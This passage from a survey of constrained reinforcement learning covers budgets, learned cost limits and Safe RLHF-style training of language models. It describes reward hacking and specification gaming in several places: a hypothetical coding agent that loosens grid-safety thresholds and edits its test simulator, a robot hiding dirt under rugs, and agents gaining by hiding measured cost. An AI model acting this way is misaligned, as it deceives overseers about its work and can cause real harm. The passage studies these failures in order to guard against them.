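Letting the agent see its remaining budget turns a limit on total cost into a limit of zero on the time spent over budget, which a large enough fixed penalty can enforce. The agent also no longer needs to randomise. Suppose the fast/slow agent runs for 50 steps and may go fast five times. If it goes fast with probability 10% on each step, it earns 230 on average but exceeds the budget in 38% of runs. If it can see its remaining budget, it goes fast for five steps and slow for the rest, earning 230 in every run without exceeding the budget.

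Sootla and colleagues proved that if the penalty is infinite, an optimal policy with a finite expected cost keeps to the budget with probability one. As a finite penalty grows, the best achievable value approaches the value under an infinite one. In practice the penalty has to be finite. On the double pendulum, raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget, but raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 increased that number, probably because such large penalties disrupt the training of the network.

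Because the method only changes the environment, it works with any learning algorithm. Sootla and colleagues combined it with PPO, TRPO and SAC on a pendulum swing-up task, training with five random seeds and testing each policy on 100 runs. None of the runs exceeded the budget, while CPO and the Lagrangian versions of the same algorithms all had some that did. If the runs were independent, zero violations in 500 would be consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6%. On the harder Safety Gym tasks, a few runs exceeded the budget. Most runs earned as much reward as under the Lagrangian method, but a few lost most of the reward by staying within the budget, which lowered the average.

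An operator can also change the budget after training. Policies trained with a budget of 60 on the double pendulum did about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, apart from a few runs that exceeded the limit. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 reduced such runs. When Sootla and colleagues removed the budget from the state but kept the penalty, the policy left much of the budget unused, since its input no longer included how much it had used.

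Sauté RL does not prevent violations during training, and Sootla and colleagues did not treat problems with several limits. In an endless task, a fixed total budget eventually runs out, after which the agent must never incur any cost again, so an operator would have to renew the budget, for example daily. Yu and colleagues avoid this by tracking the excess over a long-run average instead, but their guarantee covers only the average.

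### Limits that a designer can read

All these guarantees concern the cost the designer wrote down. A limit such as "total cost at most 25" is hard to interpret without knowing the cost of typical behaviour, so researchers sometimes train an agent without limits first to find out.

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) uses only costs that are 1 when a named behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of time the agent spends on that behaviour, so the limit is a frequency that is easy to understand. In the main example, from work on computer-controlled characters at the games company Ubisoft, a character has to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time.

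They first tried to get this behaviour with fixed penalties, testing seven weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met the requirements and did well on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

A finer search might have found a working combination of three weights, but each added requirement multiplies the number of runs by seven. With adaptive multipliers and no search over weights, the character met each requirement when it was the only one imposed.

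With five requirements at once, the character learned to satisfy all of them but stopped trying to reach the goal. Roy and colleagues solved this by adding a sixth requirement, that the character reach the goal in 99% of episodes, and using its multiplier to raise the weight on the main reward. They also had to rescale the multipliers to sum to at most 1, because otherwise a requirement that the character could not meet for a long time drove its multiplier so high that learning collapsed. With both changes, the method also worked under four requirements on a much larger map, after 50 million steps.

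The limits are still averages. A character allowed to spend 1% of its time in lava can spend 10% of one run there if it avoids lava in nine others. This is acceptable in a game, but the same limit would be a poor specification for a delivery robot near a road.

### Limits inferred from people's judgements

Some requirements are hard to state even as a frequency. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, argue that there is no reason to expect that costs are easier to design than rewards. They add that safety can depend on a sequence of events. For example, braking hard once may be fine when braking hard five times in a minute is not. Their method needs only a label, safe or unsafe, for each recorded stretch of behaviour. A neural network with memory gives each step a probability of being safe, and the product of these is the probability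 that the whole stretch is safe. A hundred steps at 0.999 give 0.90, but changing one of them to 0.1 lowers the product to 0.09. The agent must then keep the expected share of safe runs above a chosen level, which limits the probability of violation.

The labelled data must include unsafe behaviour, and Low and Kumar collected theirs while training an agent without constraints. Training such an agent is harmless in a simulator but would not be in a hospital. They generated the labels with a rule hidden from the algorithm, so the experiments did not test human judgement.

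People often find it easier to compare two runs than to score one. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn both the cost and its limit from such comparisons and from safe/unsafe labels. The standard model of comparisons, called Bradley–Terry, gives each run an estimated cost Ĉ and assumes that a person prefers run 1 to run 2 with probability

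1 / (1 + exp(Ĉ₁ − Ĉ₂))

A model can rank every run correctly by cost and still get the average cost wrong. Suppose four runs have true costs of 0, 1, 2 and 50, and the model estimates 0, 1, 2 and 3. The ranking is perfect, but the true average is 13.25 and the estimated average is 1.5, so an agent with an average cost limit of 5 would wrongly appear to meet it. Li and colleagues argue that true costs are often skewed like this, because one collision tends to lead to others, while the standard model produces roughly symmetric estimates.

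To fix this, they train the model to place unsafe runs a set distance above the safety threshold instead of just above it, and call this gap a dead zone. The table shows the true cost that agents incurred on three Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks when they learned from the true cost, the standard model or the model with a dead zone.

| Task (true limit) | True cost known | Standard model | Dead zone |
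|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 |
| Push (35) | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 |
| Button (40) | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 |

With the standard model, the agent exceeded the true limit by 20% to 35%, although the model's estimates put it within the limit. The dead zone corrected this on all three tasks, but it reduced reward on Push, where the agent earned 3.20 compared with 4.77 for an agent that knew the true cost. Doubling the size of the dead zone made the agent too cautious. The method assumes that people's judgements are free of errors and inconsistencies, but real judgements are not.

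### Rewarding outcomes and limiting actions

The limits so far have mostly concerned harm, but a designer can also limit what the agent does, whatever the consequences. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, separate an agent's mission, which the reward describes, from the norms on how it pursues the mission. In their example, a home-care robot has to remind a person to take medicine, help with a shower and make breakfast. A reward for speed is easy to write, but the fastest order may violate the expectations that breakfast usually follows the shower and that medicine follows breakfast except on days of fasting. A single reward that balances all of these is much harder to get right. They express the norms as logical rules with probabilities attached, and their algorithm finds a policy that obeys the rules and is at least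 locally optimal for the mission.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more general reason to worry about rewarding outcomes alone. The paper calls an objective consequentialist if it depends only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about. Its example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which the software triggers when sensor readings cross a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both changes raise the reward and make a catastrophic blackout more likely.

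Their theorem compares two baselines. An agent that knows nothing, such as a robot with an untrained network, falls over and does little harm. A highly capable agent with a goal unrelated to ours could rearrange the world in ways we would hate. Catastrophe means a result worse than a threshold v somewhere between these two levels. To avoid it, the designer's stated objective must contain at least this many bits of information about what the designer really wants:

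(1/p) · [ v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u)) ]

Here u is close to the value of pursuing an unrelated goal, and p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome. The expression in square brackets reflects how hard it is to point to one safe outcome. The factor 1/p arises because that outcome may be unattainable, so the designer has to cover many alternatives.

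The theorem's force depends on how extreme these numbers are. With v = 0.5, u = 0.001 and p equal to one in a billion, the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, and designers already train models on far more data than that. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues informally estimate that specifying a single outcome could take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version lets outcomes within a group share a value, but still allows no inference between groups. Human preferences have much more structure, so someone who learns that we dislike blackouts can infer a great deal about how we value floods and famines.

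In the grid example, the operator could forbid the agent from changing protective thresholds or the simulator without having to predict what those changes would lead to, but the theorem would still apply, because it holds for any set of available policies. Marklund and colleagues make a similar point about rewards: a designer can correct any particular failure once somebody has found it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. A list of forbidden actions has the same weakness. A list of *permitted* actions can limit what the agent is able to bring about, and the bound falls when few outcomes are possible.

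Marklund and colleagues propose limiting the agent's capability and continuing to update its objective. They formalise the first remedy by subtracting a penalty that grows as the agent's choice of policy moves away from a harmless baseline. They prove that with a penalty of the right strength, the agent can do better than the baseline even when the designer has supplied little information. This penalty is close to a limit on actions, although it doesn't identify which actions are wrong.

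### When a means becomes the goal

An average-reward example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how a small error in a reward can ruin a policy, and how a limit can contain the damage. An agent moves between waiting, preparing and a payoff. Waiting earns 0, and on each step the agent has a small chance of an opportunity to prepare. Preparing earns −1 per step, and the agent can stop at any time to collect a payoff of M, after which it returns to waiting. If the chance of an opportunity is 1% and M is 20, a round with one step of preparing takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, so the best policy averages 0.186 per step.

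If the designer's reward gives 0.2 rather than −1 for each preparation step, a round averages 0.198 per step, but preparing forever averages 0.2. An agent that maximises the average therefore never collects the payoff and earns a true reward of −1 on every step, the lowest possible average.

This kind of error can easily arise when a system learns its reward from people's choices. Someone comparing two short clips tends to prefer the one that leaves the agent better placed, but a common learning method treats each choice as evidence of immediate reward. If the clips are single transitions, the learned reward equals the optimal bias of each state plus a constant, so it rewards the agent for being close to a payoff. If the chance of an opportunity is 1%, the agent then prepares forever whenever M is above about 1.01.

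Limiting the share of time spent preparing changes the result. The best policy prepares on just under 1% of steps. If the agent maximises the faulty reward but may prepare on at most 1% of steps, its true average reward is 0.186, almost exactly the best possible. With a limit of 10% the average is 0.078, and with 50% it is −0.40. The 1% limit works equally well whether the faulty reward gives 0.2 or 10 for preparation, so the designer can set it without knowing how wrong the reward is, but must know that preparation is only a means and roughly how much of the time it should take. Someone who knew this might have written a better reward in the first place.

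### Can an agent game the cost as well?

One objection is that a cost, like a reward, is a function someone has to write, so it will be incomplete and the agent will exploit the gaps. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) provides a small test. A robot on a 5 × 5 grid can carry four pieces of dirt to a bin, one at a time, or hide them under rugs. It is rewarded for every cell that looks clean to a sensor, so both methods earn the same reward. Trained on this reward alone, the robot scored 23 out of 24 and delivered nothing to the bin.

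Osei then added a cost of 1 for each use of a rug and another for ending an episode with dirt still in hand. The resulting policy also scored 23, never used a rug and delivered two of the four pieces. This is a fixed penalty of 2, although the paper calls it a constraint. It has no stated limit, and the weight on the cost never changes. The penalty works because using a rug raises the sensor's reward by only 1.

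The improvement can't be credited to the penalty alone. The second robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500 and learned from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which supplied half of every batch of training data. In an earlier version, new data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and performance then fell back towards that of the first robot. All the results come from one layout.

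Osei also proved that in this grid the sensor's total gain always equals the number of deliveries plus the total cost, so the cost measures the cheating exactly. The final policy had a sensor gain of 3, with 2 deliveries and a cost of 1. Since it used no rugs, that cost must come from a piece of dirt the robot was still holding at the end, although the paper describes the policy as free of such behaviour. The identity also implies that a hard cap on the cost would guarantee a minimum number of deliveries for any given sensor score, but Osei did not train an agent under such a cap.

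The study supports the sceptic more than it first appears to. Osei wrote the cost with both tricks in mind, for a world where only a few things can happen to the dirt. If the cost had covered only rugs, the robot could still have gained by picking up a piece and never delivering it. If the robot could also block the sensor, the present cost would not cover that.

Still, limits and rewards create different incentives to cheat. An agent always gains from a higher measured reward, but it gains from a lower measured cost only while the limit restricts it. While it does, the Lagrange multiplier is the value to the agent of hiding one unit of cost. In the data centre with a 5% limit on high fans, each unrecorded high-fan minute would be worth 1.75 to the agent, almost twice the reward for a normal minute. The tightest limits therefore need the most reliable measurements, and a direct record of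 an action, such as a fan setting or the use of a rug, is usually harder to falsify than an estimate of its consequences.

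## Constraints in the training of language models

A program can track a fan's setting or the use of a rug, but a person has to read an answer to decide whether it is harmful. Nobody can read all the answers that a language model writes during training, so researchers who want to limit harmful answers train a second model to predict people's judgements and put the limit on its predictions.

### A reward for helpfulness and a limit on harm

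Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn a language model into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and these comparisons are used to train a reward model that scores answers, usually through the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers then train the language model, which is the policy, to write answers that score highly, often using PPO. The training objective also includes a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model, normally an earlier version of the same model. This divergence measures how far the new model's answer probabilities have moved from the reference model's.

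The constrained form adds a cost model c, which scores how harmful an answer is, to the reward model r, which scores how helpful it is:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ b

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, β is the weight on the KL penalty, and both averages are taken over prompts and answers.

Discounting is hardly an issue in training language models, because each answer is a short episode and the reward model scores only the finished text, so there is no endless sum to keep finite. A discount would only penalise longer answers. At γ = 0.99, an answer of 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) would keep less than 1% of its score. *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) treats the prompt as the state and the whole answer as one action, so there is only one step and nothing to discount. The next prompt also doesn't depend on the last answer,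 so every policy meets the same mix of prompts, and the objective is the average reward per answer. Developers must still choose between a fixed penalty and a limit.

### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) were, to their knowledge, the first to combine constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF. They had annotators mark each answer as safe or harmful against 14 categories of harm, then rank the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, because the two can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful, and an annotator giving a single ranking has to decide how to weigh the two. Annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, against 61.7% when they gave a single overall ranking.

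The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safe/harmful marks. The marks fix the zero point, because training pushes costs above zero for harmful answers and below zero for safe ones. For an answer with cost c, the model's predicted chance that people would call it harmful is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶜ), which is 50% at c = 0, 88% at c = 2 and 5% at c = −3.

Dai and colleagues started from the requirement that every answer to every prompt should have a cost of at most zero. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. They then used the Lagrangian method, but updated the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive.

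The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that readily gave harmful answers, and ran the whole procedure three times. Each round used newly labelled answers and new reward and cost models. From the second round, they also attacked the current model and added the prompts that had worked to the prompt set.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
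| Starting value of λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step size for λ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Cost model picks the more harmful of two answers | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
| Cost model separates safe from harmful answers | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

On a test set made largely of prompts that invite harm, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's answers. People also rated the final model much more helpful. These figures measure the whole procedure, including the attack prompts and three rounds of new labels, so they don't isolate the effect of the limit.

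Dai and colleagues compared their adaptive multiplier with fixed penalties. They trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, and had GPT-4 compare each with the starting model. Weights of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but fell short of the adaptive multiplier. A finer search between 1 and 5 might have closed the gap, and the adaptive method also had settings, which changed between rounds.

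Several later papers vary this procedure. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) applies the same limit to a method that learns from comparisons without a reinforcement learning loop. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the procedure to models that also take images and keeps the same multiplier update. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) handles several thresholds at once and addresses the oscillation described earlier. Its guarantee covers the last policy in the run, the one a developer would deploy, rather than the average of all policies. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty.

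### Limits on the reward itself

The reward model can also fail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that if training pushes a reward model's score high enough, the answers start to get worse, because the score only approximates what people want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still treats this as a central risk of RLHF and recommends checking the finished system against fresh human judgements.

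Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used constraints to reduce this problem. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of a conversation. One reward measured the reply's overlap with the real next line, and the other measured whether it had the same purpose, such as asking a question. They estimated true quality by averaging other automatic measures. When they trained on either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. They called the reward score at which quality began to fall the proxy point.

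Their best method reversed the usual problem by keeping the model as close as possible to its starting version, subject to each reward being exactly at its proxy point. The weight on a reward could become negative, so training pushed an excessive score back down. This method beat ordinary PPO with fixed weights, although the team gave both methods ten preliminary tuning runs, and it was more stable when training lasted three times as long. Setting the thresholds 10% higher or lower made the results worse.

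Finding the proxy points requires measuring true quality, an obvious weakness that Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge. They reduced the work with a variant that searches for these thresholds during one run. Their rewards were also simple formulas or classifiers, unlike the learned reward models of modern RLHF. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reproduces the method with a language model as the reward model, but still needs a better "gold" model to find the threshold.

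### Judges that reject single answers

Dai and colleagues had given up the requirement that every answer be acceptable, but Xu and colleagues at Meta restored it. In their method, Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), judges pass or reject each answer. Some judges are programs that run code or compare a number with the correct one. Others are language models that look for unsafe content, factual errors or needless refusals. The designers choose judges to cover the known weaknesses of each reward model, such as a tendency to give wrong maths solutions high scores.

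Constrained Generative Policy Optimisation (CGPO) doesn't use a Lagrange multiplier. One version converts the reward model's score into the probability that the answer beats a reference answer, then replaces it with zero if any judge rejects the answer. For example, if the model gives four answers to a maths problem and a judge rejects the two wrong ones, those two get zero and the others keep their probabilities, provided no other judge rejects them.

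| Answer | Score | Training signal without a judge | Score after the judge | Training signal with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, well written | 0.9 | +0.325 | 0 | −0.225 |
| Right, clear | 0.6 | +0.025 | 0.6 | +0.375 |
| Right, clumsy | 0.3 | −0.275 | 0.3 | +0.075 |
| Wrong, plain | 0.5 | −0.075 | 0 | −0.225 |

The training signal is the score minus the batch average. Including the judge makes both wrong answers less likely, where training would otherwise make the well-written one more likely than any other answer.

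Xu and colleagues describe this as a constrained method, but it can maximise an ordinary reward because the limit applies to each answer separately. Any acceptable answer with a positive score earns more reward than a rejected one, so the best policy never gives a rejected answer if an acceptable one exists. This is the zero-limit case described earlier, in which a fixed penalty is enough.

The tests of CGPO used Meta's Llama 3.0 70B, trained on five kinds of task with mostly open-source data. Compared with PPO, CGPO scored 7.4% better on a test of general chat, 12.5% better on a test of harder questions and 5% better on a coding test. PPO's coding results collapsed partway through training, while CGPO's kept improving. Some of CGPO's gain probably comes from the extra information its judges provide, since a program that checks the answer to a maths problem gives information that a model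 of people's preferences doesn't. The method also depends on the judges being right, because nothing in it corrects a safety judge that passes harmful answers.

### Finding the right weight after training

Retraining a model for every new safety requirement is expensive. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the multiplier λ when the model answers. Its method, LARA, works best with best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and a program returns the one with the highest r − λc.

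| Answer | Helpfulness r | Cost c | λ = 0 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous details | 8 | 6 | **8** | 4.4 | −4 |
| Useful answer without them | 5 | −2 | 5 | **6.2** | 9 |
| Refusal | 3 | −5 | 3 | 6.0 | **13** |

The system needs a value of λ between the two extremes, and the KL penalty makes it easier to find. Chittepu and colleagues show that for a fixed λ the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp((r − λc)/β). In the fast/slow example, suppose the reference policy goes fast half the time and β is 1. The odds of going fast are then e^(6−λ), so a λ of about 8.2 gives the 10% policy. With the KL penalty, each λ has a single best policy, which removes the earlier tie at λ = 6. The average cost also falls steadily as λ rises, so a program can find the right value by repeatedly halving the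 search interval.

The old objection to fixed penalties is much weaker in this setting, because the right weight reproduces the limit. But a 20% limit needs a different weight, 7.4. The weight also depends on the prompts, and Chittepu and colleagues warn that it may be wrong if people's real prompts differ from those used to set it. They suggest choosing a somewhat higher value as a safeguard.

They also proved that the estimated weight approaches the correct one as the number of sample prompts and answers grows, but the bound is far too loose for practical use. With scores between −1 and 1, β = 1 and λ at most 2, one of its terms is still about 80 with a million answers per prompt, and the theorem requires the total to be below 1. Best-of-N also doesn't sample exactly from the policy in the formula, so the match with the limit is approximate.

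In experiments on two models with 3 billion parameters, best-of-N broke the limit when λ was below the calculated value and reduced helpfulness more than necessary when λ was above it. On 1,024 test prompts, LARA with best-of-N did about as well as a method related to Safe RLHF that also retrains the model but needs less computation. Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and safety. Methods that apply the weight to each token while the model writes mostly did poorly, and some produced less helpful answers than the original model.

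The result also depended on which model judged it. The cost model released by Dai and colleagues showed large differences between no penalty and a strong one. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, best-of-N scored about the same for helpfulness and harmlessness at every λ. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini merging the two qualities into one, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the released models. That is plausible, but part of the measured safety gain may also appear mainly when the judges are cost models trained on similar data.

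### Limits on more than the estimated average

An average cost measured on a sample of prompts may meet the limit by luck. According to Chittepu and colleagues, HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the ordinary limit with a high-confidence guarantee. Such a guarantee usually comes from testing a model on prompts not used in its training and accepting it only if a cautious estimate of its cost is within the limit. Suppose the limit is −3, the measured average is −3.1 and the standard deviation is 5. With 1,000 test prompts, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is −2.84, so the model fails. With 10,000 it is −3.02, so the model passes.

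This protects against a misleading sample but not against a misleading cost model, and it does not control how the cost is spread over the answers. RAD (2026) addresses the spread by comparing whole distributions of cost. In the simplest version of this idea, the new model must be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of cost. A rare disaster then counts even if the average hides it, although the standard is only as good as the reference model.

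Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, treat constrained training as a special case of training a policy to do well under the worst of a range of objectives. In a constrained problem, the range covers all the weights that an opponent might put on the cost. Their algorithm alternates between finding the worst objective and improving the policy. They tried it on Pythia-70m, a very small language model, with data from Safe RLHF, and reported that the training objective fell and then levelled off.

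This is weak evidence about safety. The objective also changes when the weight on the cost changes, so its decline doesn't show that the model met a limit. The team didn't report how often the model gave harmful answers. Their convergence theorem assumes that the objective curves downwards as the opponent's choice varies, but the ordinary Lagrangian is linear in λ.

### What the threshold measures

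In the second round of Safe RLHF, the average cost had to be at most −3. Like any limit on an average, this one can be met despite rare severe failures. If one answer in 10,000 has a cost of 20 instead of −3, the average rises by only 0.0023.

The average cost depends on the prompts as well as the answers. If half the prompts are harmless questions with an average cost of −6, the answers to the dangerous half can average 0 and still meet a limit of −3. At a cost of 0, the cost model rates an answer as equally likely to be harmful or harmless. The same slack let an agent use in one state the budget it had earned in another. Dai and colleagues changed the mix of prompts in each round, so a limit of −3 did not impose the same requirement on the answers in the second and third rounds.

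The costs being averaged are also hard to compare. A cost partly reflects how sure people would be that an answer is harmful, so a crude insult may get a higher cost than a subtly wrong dose of medicine. The rankings add information about severity, but only between answers to the same prompt. The safe/harmful marks give the cost model a common zero across prompts but don't set a common scale, and Xu and colleagues point out that reward models trained on comparisons within a prompt can have quite different ranges for different prompts.

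Training can exploit a cost model's mistakes, as it can a reward model's. In the last round, the cost model misclassified about one answer in seven, and a language model trained to lower its cost will tend to find answers that the cost model wrongly classifies as safe. The multiplier puts less weight on cost once the average cost is within the limit, which reduces this tendency. Dai and colleagues also trained a new cost model in every round on answers from the latest language model, which gave people a chance to catch such mistakes.

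The strongest evidence that they largely succeeded is that the 2.45% figure comes from people rather than the cost model. But the figure is an average. A million prompts like those in the test would produce about 24,500 harmful answers, and the figure doesn't show how bad the worst would be. It also covers only single replies. An agent that works for hours can do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless, which a cost model that reads one answer would miss.

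### Rules that allow no exchange

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, mostly explains why the model should act in certain ways, but it keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. These rules have no threshold, and good behaviour elsewhere doesn't make breaking one acceptable. If a rule forbids an action, the model can always obey by declining, which avoids the problem of limits that no policy can meet.

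Among mathematical constraints, a written rule is closest to the zero limit that CGPO's judges enforce on every answer, but it is not a constrained optimisation because it has no cost signal, no multiplier and no theorem about how often the trained model will obey. Training on a text can make violations very unlikely but not impossible, and people have to test the finished model to find out how unlikely they are. The model must also recognise when the rule applies. It may refuse a direct request for help with a weapon but fail to notice the same request split into ten harmless-looking parts.

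Developers can measure whether average harm is within a threshold, change the threshold by a known amount and trade it against helpfulness. A threshold therefore suits common, mild harms such as rude language or careless advice, but not harms that nobody would accept, however rare.

### What laboratories have disclosed

There is little public evidence that commercial models are trained with constrained objectives. Moskovitz and colleagues used GPT-2, Dai and colleagues worked at a university, and the Meta team described a research run, which doesn't show how Meta trains the models it releases.

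Older accounts of commercial training describe other ways to balance helpfulness and harmlessness. Dai and colleagues note that OpenAI, in its GPT-4 report, and Anthropic, in a paper, disclosed using prompts designed to provoke harm during RLHF. They cite Meta's Llama 2 as an example of training that requires people to adjust the weights between rewards and costs by hand. Xu and colleagues describe the typical strategy in 2024 as rewarding helpfulness on safe prompts and harmlessness on unsafe ones. None of these methods sets a limit that an algorithm has to meet, though practice may have changed since.

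A published constitution lists the rules a company wants its model to follow, but not the objective that its training maximised. To check whether a model stays within a limit on harm, an outsider would need the threshold, the prompts and the cost model. Dai and colleagues released their data and code along with the settings in the table above, which allowed other teams to use their cost model as a judge.
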